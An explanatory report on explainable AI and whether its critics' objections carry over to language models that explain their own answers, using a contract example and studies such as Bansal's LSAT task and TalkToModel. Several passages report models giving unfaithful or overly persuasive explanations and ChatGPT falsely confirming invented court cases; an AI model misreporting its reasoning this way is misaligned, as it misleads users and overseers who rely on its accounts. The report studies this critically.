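# Do the objections to explainable AI apply to language models that explain themselves?

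## Explainable AI and the explanations that language models write

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make an AI system's outputs understandable to people. It grew quickly in the 2010s, as machine-learning systems came into use in medicine, finance, transport and defence. These systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and even their developers often cannot tell why they produced a particular output.

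Older AI systems were easier to follow because they applied explicit rules and could print a trace of the steps they had taken. But Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that these traces fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings does not by itself explain much to the person using it.

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, have changed the form that explanations take. They explain their own answers in fluent prose, with no extra effort from the user. Before these models became widespread, a group of psychologists and cognitive scientists objected that explainable AI neglected its users' goals.

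### Heat maps and weighted features

Much of the earlier work dealt with classifiers, systems that sort an input into one of several categories. For images, the typical explanation was a heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built one of the standard methods. An image-recognition network passes a picture through many layers, and the last of the layers that preserve the picture's layout holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each with high values where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the network's score for one category, say "dog", and calculates how much that score would change with a small change in each cell of each map. The average over the cells gives the map its weight:

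$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for category $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The method adds the maps in proportion to their weights and discards negative totals, which leaves the regions that raise the score. The user sees the result as colour over the photograph. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the colour covers the dog for the category "dog" and the cat for the category "cat".

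The other typical product was a short list of features with weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that produces such a list for any classifier, without looking inside it. LIME breaks the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It makes thousands of variants with some pieces missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple model to the results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. Formally, it looks for the explanation

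$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g}\,\bigl[\,D_x(f, g) + C(g)\,\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate simple model, $D_x(f, g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on variants close to the input $x$, and $C(g)$ is a penalty that grows with the complexity of $g$. In their illustration, a classifier predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

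Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people recognize a bad system. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing which parts of the images drove its predictions. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

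That result favors explanations, but the readers were trained and anyone could see the flaw once the snow was highlighted. Another example from the same paper is less encouraging. An image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME traced the error to the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues remarked that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even when its top answer is wrong, because the mistake looks reasonable. That may be fair for someone deciding whether to use the network at all, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which guitar is in the picture.

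### The DARPA programme

The largest organised effort of the period was a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write that the programme was conceived in 2015 and that its research ran from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, the programme aimed to produce models that are easier to explain without much loss of accuracy, and to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems they work with.

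The explanations were intended for end users with a job to do. Gunning and Aha give the examples of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a route. Such a user would want to know why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it. Eleven teams built explainable systems for data analysis or autonomous machines. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to test their work.

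Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists the members of that psychology group as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. This report calls them and their co-authors the naturalistic critics, after naturalistic decision making, the study of how people reason in real work. They criticised explainable AI from inside its best-known programme, whose tests they helped to write.

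Those tests were more demanding than the usual practice of asking people whether they liked an explanation. Besides satisfaction, the measures Gunning and Aha list include the quality of the explanation against set criteria, the user's mental model (their understanding of what the system does, how, and where it fails), task performance, and appropriate trust and reliance. The teams were to compare users who received full explanations with those who received partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

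By the programme's last year, its studies had involved about 12,700 participants. Turek's 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the system was wrong, and the mental effort of reading them could make performance worse. The slides list these findings as takeaways, without effect sizes.

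DARPA's focus on the end user has lasted. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still adopts DARPA's framework, and its main goal is to calibrate users' trust, which means matching it to the system's reliability.

### Four kinds of model self-explanation

Heat maps and feature lists are hard to apply to language models. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that methods such as LIME require too much computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that research into a model's internal workings produces results only specialists can read. A paragraph of plain English from the model itself takes little computation, and anyone can follow it. A *model self-explanation* is text in which a language model accounts for its own answer or plan. There are four kinds.

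A **post-hoc explanation** is a justification that a model writes after giving its answer, for example because the user asks why. (The older literature also applies "post-hoc" to methods like LIME.) Most post-hoc explanations argue for the answer, but a two-sided explanation argues both for and against it.

A **reasoning trace**, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. The practice began in 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when prompted to write out steps. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to do this unprompted. A trace resembles the printout of an old rule-based system, but that printout listed rules the program had applied. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's trace shows how the model reached its answer.

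A **reasoning summary** is a shortened version of the trace, written for the user. The **stated rationale for a plan** is the reasons a model gives for the steps it proposes and their order. The rationale matters most when an assistant carries out tasks as well as answering questions, because a user who approves the plan is approving actions.

Users of the best-known products mostly see summaries of the model's reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI has withheld the raw traces of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 exposes its trace, so Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used it in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* to study how people respond to each kind of text. They also note that OpenAI's openly released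 GPT-OSS models display a readable commentary that is distinct from the tokens the model generates on the way to its answer. Users of any chat assistant can get a post-hoc explanation by asking for one.

The labels can mislead. When OpenAI published the reasoning behind a mathematical proof in 2026, an employee said the company had released the chain of thought, but Quanta Magazine describes the document as a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. The model that gives the answer also doesn't always write the explanation. In the study by Palod and colleagues, R1 supplied the answers and the traces, while a second model wrote the summaries and a third wrote the post-hoc explanations.

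### An example: the contract and clause 9

Suppose a manager wants to end her company's supply contract. She gives an AI assistant the file and asks whether the company can still cancel. The assistant replies that the company may cancel by 1 June and cites clause 9. Clause 9 allowed this when the parties signed, but a later amendment, also in the file, replaced the clause and removed that right. The answer is wrong, even though anyone can read the cited clause in the file.

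The table gives an invented version of each kind of explanation for this answer.

| Kind | What the manager might read |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | "Clause 9 lets either party end the contract by written notice up to 1 June. That date has not passed, so you are still in time." |
| Reasoning trace | "Need the termination terms. Clause 9: written notice by 1 June. There is an amendment at the back, probably prices. Today is in May. So yes, can cancel, cite clause 9." |
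| Reasoning summary | "Found the termination clause and checked the notice date against today's date." |
| Stated rationale for a plan | "Draft the notice today, send it by courier this week, then approach other suppliers. The notice comes first because clause 9 sets the only fixed deadline." |

Only the trace mentions the amendment, in half a line that a busy reader could easily skip, and its guess about what the amendment contains is wrong. The summary omits even this mention. A two-sided version of the post-hoc explanation might have added that the file contains an amendment and that the June date no longer holds if the amendment changes clause 9. The plan does the most immediate damage because it has the manager send a notice under a clause that no longer exists.

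### Plausibility, faithfulness, trust and reliance

All four texts are easy to believe. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems, which depends on the person reading it. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot the flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that a layperson finds persuasive. Similarly, a contract lawyer would probably ask about amendments right away.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. In its post-hoc explanation, the model attributes its answer to clause 9. The text of clause 9 may have produced the answer, or the model might have given the same date without the clause because the manager had mentioned June in her question. We can't tell which from the wording of the explanation, and researchers have found reasons to doubt that such explanations are reliably faithful. A faithful explanation can also accompany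 a wrong answer. If the model did draw its answer from clause 9, its explanation is faithful, but the notice the manager is about to send is still useless.

*Trust* is the user's belief that the system, or one of its answers, will be right. *Reliance* is acting on the output, and *over-reliance* is acting on a wrong output. Ribeiro and colleagues combined trust and reliance when they defined trusting a prediction as trusting it enough to act on it, but a user can have one without the other. For example, the manager may tell a researcher that she is sceptical of AI and still send the notice because the deadline is close.

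*Discrimination* is the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. It is easy to confuse with a general readiness to accept outputs. Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight answers, four right and four wrong. Suppose that, without explanations, a participant accepts two right answers and two wrong ones, and so judges four of the eight correctly. If explanations lead her to accept all eight, she has become readier to accept answers, but she still judges only four correctly. If they instead lead her to accept three right answers and one wrong one, she still accepts four in total but now judges six correctly, so her discrimination has improved.

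Psychologists use "self-explanation" for a person's own effort to work something out. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues use it this way in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for the DARPA programme, when they warn that experiments tacitly leave users with "the burden of self-explanation". This report uses "explaining to oneself" for that effort and "model self-explanation" only for text from a language model.

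### The question and three answers to it

The naturalistic critics had heat maps, feature lists and similar displays in mind when they formed their objections. Language models now explain their own answers and plans in prose, and there are three views on whether the objections still apply. One is that they do, because a fluent paragraph can fail to fit the user's task and lead to misplaced trust as easily as a heat map can, and researchers still judge it by the wrong measures. Another is that conversation resolves them, because a user who can ask follow-up questions can get the explanation she needs. The third, which Herrewijnen and colleagues partly share, is that people should treat the explanation as an argument to check, whether or not it reports how the model reached its answer.

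## The three objections and the case that they carry over

The naturalistic critics set out their objections most fully in two papers. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 40 years of research on how people come to understand AI. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) presents twelve principles that draw on the DARPA programme. Most of their examples are systems that classify images, help with diagnoses or control vehicles.

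Other researchers have extended the objections to language models. For example, *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) argues that language models make it even harder to "open the black box" for people who aren't AI experts, and that research on explanation should therefore start from people instead of algorithms.

### What the user is trying to do

The critics' first complaint is that developers treated an explanation as a product to hand over. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram from 2018, which reflects the thinking behind much early work, including DARPA's. In the diagram, the system generates an explanation and gives it to the user. If the explanation is good, the user is satisfied, understands the system better and performs better. The critics call this "spoon feeding".

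Their own diagram includes a loop in which a user tries, from the first instructions onwards, to work out for herself how the system behaves. She forms a mental model, uses the system, notices results that don't fit, and revises the model. Any explanation she receives is an input to this effort. The diagram shows performance as the joint result of the user and the system, and this performance in turn affects what she understands. The first of the twelve principles gives developers corresponding advice: "Explain unto others in such a way as to help them explain to themselves."

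Therefore, no text or picture is an explanation in itself. Users need to explore, for example by trying unusual cases or revisiting old ones after the system has learned from new data. A ready-made explanation can even impair learning if it doesn't encourage users to look for patterns.

The critics had several kinds of evidence for this. They had analysed a large collection of cases in which someone received an explanation of a complex system. Developers distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a single decision, but in these cases people mixed the two. The critics also point to research on how people use explanations in practice:

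- Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that users of interpretability tools typically didn't use them as the designers had intended.
- Lamia Alam, a co-author of the 2021 paper, found that physicians explain different things at different points in a diagnosis. When she tested a simulated diagnostic AI, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.
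- Gajos and Mamykina asked people to make judgements about nutrition with help from an AI. People who saw only the explanation, without the AI's recommendation, decided better and learned more than people who saw the recommendation, with or without an explanation.

The nutrition study poses a problem for the delivery model, in which the user receives a decision and then reads the reasons for it. Participants seem to have thought harder when they had to reach the decision themselves.

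Alam's result fits another of the principles, that people want an explanation when something triggers the need, such as a surprise or a goal they are struggling to reach. Hoffman and colleagues collected the triggers that researchers had reported, which the table below lists in slightly simplified wording.

| The user's question | What she needs to understand | What she wants to achieve |
|---|---|---|
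| How do I use it? | Its use | Her main task |
| How does it work? | Its mechanism | A feeling of satisfaction |
| Will it help me do my job better? | Its usefulness | Her main task |
| What did it just do? | Its mechanism | A feeling of knowing enough |
| What does it achieve? | Its function | Something useful |
| What will it do next? | What she can observe of it | Trust and reliance |
| How much effort will it take? | Its usability | Her main task |
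| What can't it do? | Its function | Trust and reliance |
| What do I do if it is wrong? | What to anticipate | Control |
| How do I avoid its failures? | What may surprise her | Adaptation or a workaround |
| What if the input had been different? | Its mechanism | Curiosity, trust and reliance |
| Why didn't it do something else? | What to anticipate, what may surprise her | Curiosity, trust and reliance |
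| What do I do if I distrust it? | What she can observe of it | Trust and reliance |
| How can I repair or improve it? | Its usefulness | Her main task, satisfaction, adaptation |

A heat map helps answer perhaps two or three of these questions. Five of the fourteen are about errors, limits or distrust, and several others are about getting a job done. Hoffman and colleagues accept that some developers may not consider themselves responsible for answering all of them.

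The right explanation also depends on who is asking. Experts often prefer less detail because they can fill in the causal links themselves. A trainer needs to know how a system misleads people as well as how it works, and some users need to understand it well enough to explain it to someone else. Some people are happy with explanations even if they have gaps or flaws. Mueller and colleagues found it remarkable that most explainable systems offered everyone the same explanation despite these differences.

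The critics do widely recommend explanations that draw contrasts, because explaining why something is the case involves explaining why it is not something else. Cases near the boundary between two outputs are especially useful, since a small change in the input changes the output. But examples of failure will only frustrate a user who doesn't already know what normal behaviour looks like.

The contract example illustrates the argument that these objections apply to language models. The assistant explains clause 9 without being asked, though the manager could have read the clause herself. She has to decide whether to send a notice, so she needs to know what the assistant might have missed and what happens if it is wrong, both of which are questions from the table. Her prompt didn't mention her plans, so the assistant couldn't choose the explanation she needed. A contrast would have helped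 her a great deal: the June date holds if nothing later in the file changes clause 9, but not otherwise.

Mueller and colleagues also describe a scale that ranks explanations by how well they support the user's own effort to understand. Highlighted features rank just above no explanation at all. Examples of failures rank much higher, and diagnoses of failures rank highest, although the critics don't claim that higher-ranked explanations always work better. The assistant's post-hoc explanation would rank low, because it names one feature of the file and doesn't indicate where the assistant tends to fail. A reasoning trace might rank higher, but only if it shows how the model actually reached its answer.

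Unrequested explanations may also have drawbacks. In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues point out that people expect a speaker to leave out what the listener already knows. A listener who is given such an explanation anyway may wrongly conclude that she hadn't understood. Hoffman and colleagues say it remains unclear whether explanations that are always on display make performance worse.

This part of the case relies more on similarity than on measurement, because the critics' evidence comes from other kinds of systems. One relevant difference is that the manager can tell a language model, but not a heat map, what she is trying to decide. If she doesn't think to do so, however, she gets the same generic explanation as everyone else.

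### Justified trust and justified mistrust

Palod and colleagues describe the original goal of explanation techniques as increasing users' trust. The critics thought this was the wrong goal. According to Mueller and colleagues, an explanation should increase trust only where the system deserves it. They distinguish justified from unjustified trust and mistrust, and count both justified kinds as good outcomes. By this standard, an explanation that led the manager to doubt the answer about clause 9 would have succeeded.

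The critics worried about explanations that persuade people without helping them understand the system. In the 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues say that explanations do aim to persuade, but only by helping the user understand how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. More explanatory material may simply make people feel that a system is trustworthy, and whatever makes an explanation persuasive can also lead people to trust a bad system.

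Hoffman and colleagues write that people at work always feel some mixture of the four attitudes, and that the mixture keeps changing. They also did not expect trust to settle at the right level and stay there. Reliance can collapse when a system makes a mistake that no person would make, such as confusing a turtle with a rifle.

Some of the strongest evidence that explanations produce unjustified trust came from outside the group. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one of them, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is more accurate than the people it helps, anything that makes them agree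 with it more often will improve their results, whether or not they can tell when it is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

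About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, it was a prose argument of at most two sentences. The researchers adapted the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote those for incorrect answers in the same style, because the book explained only the correct ones.

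On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than people working alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On the beer reviews, for instance, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with highlights that supported the AI's answer.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made them more likely to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was right. A smaller pilot with beer reviews had shown the same pattern.

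The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every item whether they had been right, but most users of a chat assistant get no such feedback. The manager, for example, may not learn of her mistake until the supplier's lawyer writes to her.

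The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which added an argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They might have doubted the AI's answer without being able to find a better one.

The LSAT task is the closest of the three to a language model's post-hoc explanation. People read a fluent argument for an answer, and the argument was just as fluent when the answer was wrong. The task differs in that people wrote the arguments and a confidence score appeared beside them. Still, it shows that the critics' worry about trust applies to more than heat maps.

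The way language models are trained may also make them worse in this respect. Developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who can't check an explanation can still tell whether it is clear and convincing, so training may reward these qualities even when the explanation is wrong. Palod and colleagues speculate that this is why post-hoc explanations can be too persuasive, but their experiment didn't compare models with different training. Raters who can check an answer may also reward accuracy, so the size of the effect is unknown.

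Palod and colleagues, in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, also argue that the basic problem has changed. In their account, earlier AI systems, like the chess program Deep Blue, were experts in a single domain. They were reliable but opaque, and researchers had to find a way to make users trust a system that couldn't communicate in their language. Language models readily explain their answers in the user's language, but there is no guarantee that the answers are correct or the explanations faithful.

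That history is slightly oversimplified. The husky classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built was both opaque and unreliable, and the critics who asked for justified mistrust assumed that some systems would be unreliable. But the contrast shows why persuasion matters more when a system is often wrong. Suppose explanations lead a user to accept every answer. Out of 100 answers, she accepts five errors if the system is right 95% of the time, and 50 if it is right half the time, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. A more accurate model would reduce the number of errors she accepts, but it would not make her better at noticing the ones that remain.

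### Satisfaction, plausibility and performance

The critics' third objection is about how researchers decide that an explanation works. Mueller and colleagues describe a common pattern in which developers first assert what makes an explanation good, for instance that it should be simple. The developers then build a system that produces simple explanations and call it explainable, without checking whether the assertion was right or whether the system helps anyone do anything.

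Even when researchers do ask users, they may ask the wrong question, because an explanation can satisfy users without improving their understanding or performance. In Alam's research, explanations of individual decisions made people more satisfied at the time, while explanations of the whole system affected how well people thought they understood it by the end. Neither satisfaction nor perceived understanding is the same as understanding the system. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002.

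Bansal and colleagues' study illustrates the gap between satisfaction and performance. Among people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence on the LSAT questions, 45% said that its assistance had helped them, compared with 63% of those who also received the adaptive explanations. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A researcher who had asked only whether the AI helped would have concluded that the explanations worked.

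Plausibility scores can lead to the same mistake with language models. It is easy to show people a model's explanation and ask how convincing it is, but a high score doesn't mean that the explanation is true or that reading it will help anyone make better decisions.

*LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Howard University, collected 240 responses from language models to decision problems, many of them maritime or military. In one, the model had to help decide whether an approaching object was a ship. Three to five people rated each response on several five-point scales. The average for "grounding transparency", which is whether a response makes its assumptions, sources or reasoning clear, was 2.43. The averages for plausibility and for actionability, which is whether a response gives the reader clear steps to take, were about a point higher or more. Responses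 that people rated as plausible and actionable often had weak grounding or none, so those ratings can miss a lack of grounding.

The raters also disagreed a great deal. Nias and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 across the scales. They attribute the low agreement partly to real ambiguity in the responses. It also means that no single score, including the one for grounding, should carry much weight. Nobody in the study had to make a decision based on a response, so the study can't show that plausible but ungrounded text leads to worse decisions.

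People can also dislike an explanation that helps them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compares styles of AI advice for judging information. One participant disliked a style even though it seemed to lead to more correct answers. This is only one person's remark, but it is the reverse of the LSAT result, and a satisfaction survey would miss it too.

Alam found that written rationales did not increase users' satisfaction with her simulated diagnostic system. Language models may write better rationales than that system gave, but researchers can't assume that people will like an explanation just because it is in plain English.

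Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) examines models that judge whether answers are correct. The experiment attaches different texts to 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers. The texts are ordinary explanations, deliberately persuasive ones, or *placebic explanations*, which have the form of an explanation but carry no useful information. As the title indicates, a plausible explanation can also mislead a model acting as judge. If so, the model will give higher scores for the same persuasiveness that the critics warned about in explanations for people.

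### Explanations from another run of the model

Methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME have faults, but they derive their explanations from the system itself. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's explanation has no such connection to the model. If he is right, the case that the objections carry over is stronger, because the user gets a more persuasive explanation that is less connected to the system it describes.

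Sarkar points out that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one word or part of a word at a time from the earlier conversation. A real account of how the answer arose would have to draw on information such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations, which are the values it computed internally while producing the answer. He concludes that if the model has no access to this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it.

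Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't change this. The request may improve the answer, since it affects everything the model writes, but the explanation is still predicted text. Sarkar objects even to the word "rationalisation", because it implies that the model has looked back on what it did. He proposes "exoplanation" for a statement that looks like an explanation of a process but comes from outside that process.

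Sarkar's main example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the decisions by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. This reply was a second false claim, not an explanation of how the model had produced the first, but it illustrates Sarkar's point that the second text deserves no more authority than the first. The manager would run the same risk if she asked the assistant whether it was sure about clause 9 and took a confident reply as confirmation.

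He also expects people to think less critically when an explanation is always available, and to lose confidence in AI systems once they discover that the explanations don't explain. He cites no evidence for either prediction. The research he does cite, including a study in which people trusted meaningless explanations, supports a different claim, that adding an explanation can make a false statement more persuasive.

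The argument about access is a strong reason to doubt that a model can simply look up why it gave an answer, but it is weaker as proof that the explanation must be wrong. In the contract example, clause 9 is in the file both when the model answers and when it explains. If the clause produced the answer, the model could easily name it in a second run over the same file, and the explanation would be correct without any access to the first run. Sarkar's conclusion also depends on the premise that a model has no usable information about its own processing, and only experiments can settle whether that is true of a particular model. He cites several experiments that found models misrepresenting the reasons for their outputs.

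Sarkar agrees with the critics that users mainly need help with a decision. If an AI writes a spreadsheet formula, the user wants to know what the formula does, and a description of how the model works internally would probably confuse her. So he still sees a use for exoplanations, as long as the interface makes clear what they are.

His argument fits post-hoc explanations best. He published it before OpenAI released o1, and reasoning traces are a harder case. The trace is part of the input from which the model generates its answer, so unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can influence the answer. But a trace can influence the answer without being a complete or accurate record of what produced it.

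## The case that conversation answers the objections

Sarkar's argument concerns a single text that a model writes about an earlier answer, but a user of a chat assistant can also say what she is trying to decide, ask why the answer isn't something else, or describe a different case. Unlike a heat map, this kind of conversation has the qualities the critics had asked for in an explanation: it is interactive, fitted to the user, built on contrasts and open to follow-up.

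Hoffman and colleagues recommended that explainable systems borrow from tutoring software, which estimates what a learner understands and chooses the next step accordingly. They conceded that this might demand a lot of developers. A language model makes this much easier because it can adjust its wording and level of detail to what the user has told it.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind present the most ambitious version of this view in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They propose that the model should take the initiative. Over several turns, it would track what a person knows and where she is confused, and use this to help her understand the model itself. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess program teaches a player a concept no human has discovered, by setting puzzles slightly beyond her ability. In the contract example,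 an assistant that inferred that the manager was about to send a notice might mention the amendment before she asked.

### Problems known since the expert systems

Developers were building explanation into AI long before the DARPA programme. MYCIN, a rule-based medical system, had an explanation component by 1977, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes language models that explain themselves as a continuation of that work. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers working on expert systems, tutoring programs and software assistants found difficulties that Hoffman and colleagues list for today's developers. The table sets out their list, but the judgements in the right-hand column are not theirs.

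| Known problem | Could conversation help? |
|---|---|
| Explaining both how the system works and why it made one decision | Yes, the user can ask about either |
| Giving the reasons behind a procedure | Yes, she can ask about any step |
| Matching explanations to goals that change | Yes, she can state the new goal |
| Users who prefer their own goals to the system's advice | Partly, she can raise objections, but the replies may just be persuasive |
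| Letting users test explanations and find the system's limits | Only if the system actually runs the test cases |
| Building help into the application | Yes, a chat assistant explains in the same window |
| Correcting misread explanations | Yes, if the misreading comes to light |
| Errors that lead to further errors until nobody can untangle them | Doubtful, since each reply builds on the earlier ones |
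| Help that annoys people | Partly, she can ask only when she wants to |

Conversation most clearly improves on a fixed display when the user's goals change. The manager may first ask whether the company can cancel and then want to know what a late notice would cost. A fixed display would need a new design to answer the second question, but with a language model she only has to type it.

Misread explanations are a harder problem, although the critics themselves list dialogue as the remedy. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Some saw that a feature had counted against an applicant and concluded that he should increase it, which the explanation didn't show. They then questioned a conversational system that answered with a more suitable explanation, but they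 often kept their misreadings because it never told them what was wrong with their inference. The researchers then built a version that checks whether the explanation on screen supports the user's conclusion and tells the user when it doesn't. In a study with 316 people, this version made participants better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

To learn an assistant's limits, a user can ask it what it would do in a different case. It matters a great deal whether the assistant then tries the case or only describes what it would do.

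### What practitioners asked for

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods in their work, for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, both of which score how much each feature contributed to an output. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood those of any other method.

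Twenty-five of the 26 participants disliked that they couldn't have a conversation with an explanation, and 24 disliked having no idea how accurate it was. Many wanted to treat the model as "another colleague" whom they could ask about a decision. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five principles from these interviews. An interactive system should match each request to a suitable explanation, give informative answers, state how confident it is in them, reduce the user's work, and take the earlier conversation into account. They also hoped that such a system would lower users' trust in a model when questioning revealed that it was right for the wrong reasons, which is close to the critics' idea of justified mistrust.

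The interviewees were experienced users describing what they wanted from a tool they didn't yet have. Critics would point out that people may like a conversation that doesn't help them. Still, the interviews show that people with a professional interest in explanations found one-off displays frustrating.

Lakkaraju and colleagues sketched a design with four parts: one to interpret the question, one to run an explanation method, one to write the response, and one to display it to the user. They warned that free-form replies from a language model can be unpredictable and wrong, and suggested scripted replies where that would be unacceptable.

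### How TalkToModel answers a question

Several of the same researchers then built a system along these lines. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes software that explains classifiers trained on tables of data, such as patient records. The software uses a language model only to translate the user's questions, and the classifier it explains is a separate system.

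Suppose a nurse asks what a diabetes classifier predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher.

1. The language model translates her question into a small programming language with about two dozen operations. Here the translation would select the patients over 30, request predictions, raise BMI by 10 and request predictions again. The system prevents the language model from writing anything that breaks the rules of this language.
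2. The system runs the operations on the classifier. In the example that Slack and colleagues give, the classifier predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% after the change.
3. The system inserts the results into sentence templates. Slack and colleagues chose templates over freely generated text to keep invented content out of the replies.

If the nurse then asks how important BMI is "for the over thirty group", the system can retrieve her earlier selection from the conversation.

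That last question calls for a feature-importance method, and such methods can disagree. TalkToModel runs several versions of LIME and SHAP and tests their explanations against the classifier. The test adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest. If those features really matter, the classifier's output should change a lot. The score is

$$F = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\,f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k)\,\bigr|$$

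where $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives for the patient $x$, $\epsilon_n$ is random noise, and $m_k$ restricts the noise to the $k$ features ranked highest. $N$ is the number of noisy copies, 10,000 in practice, and $K$ is half the number of features. The system normally shows the explanation with the highest score.

Mistakes can still enter at the translation step. On three sets of test questions, the best translator got between 63.5% and 76.8% of the questions exactly right. A wrong translation can give the user a correct answer to a question she didn't ask. The templates help somewhat because they repeat the conditions, for example "on data with age greater than 30".

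Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that offered similar analyses. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning answered questions about the diabetes classifier. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7% with the dashboard. Of the questions they answered, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. Nearly half of their mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps to find the right display. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from reaching the right explanation quickly. The study didn't test whether anyone made better medical decisions.

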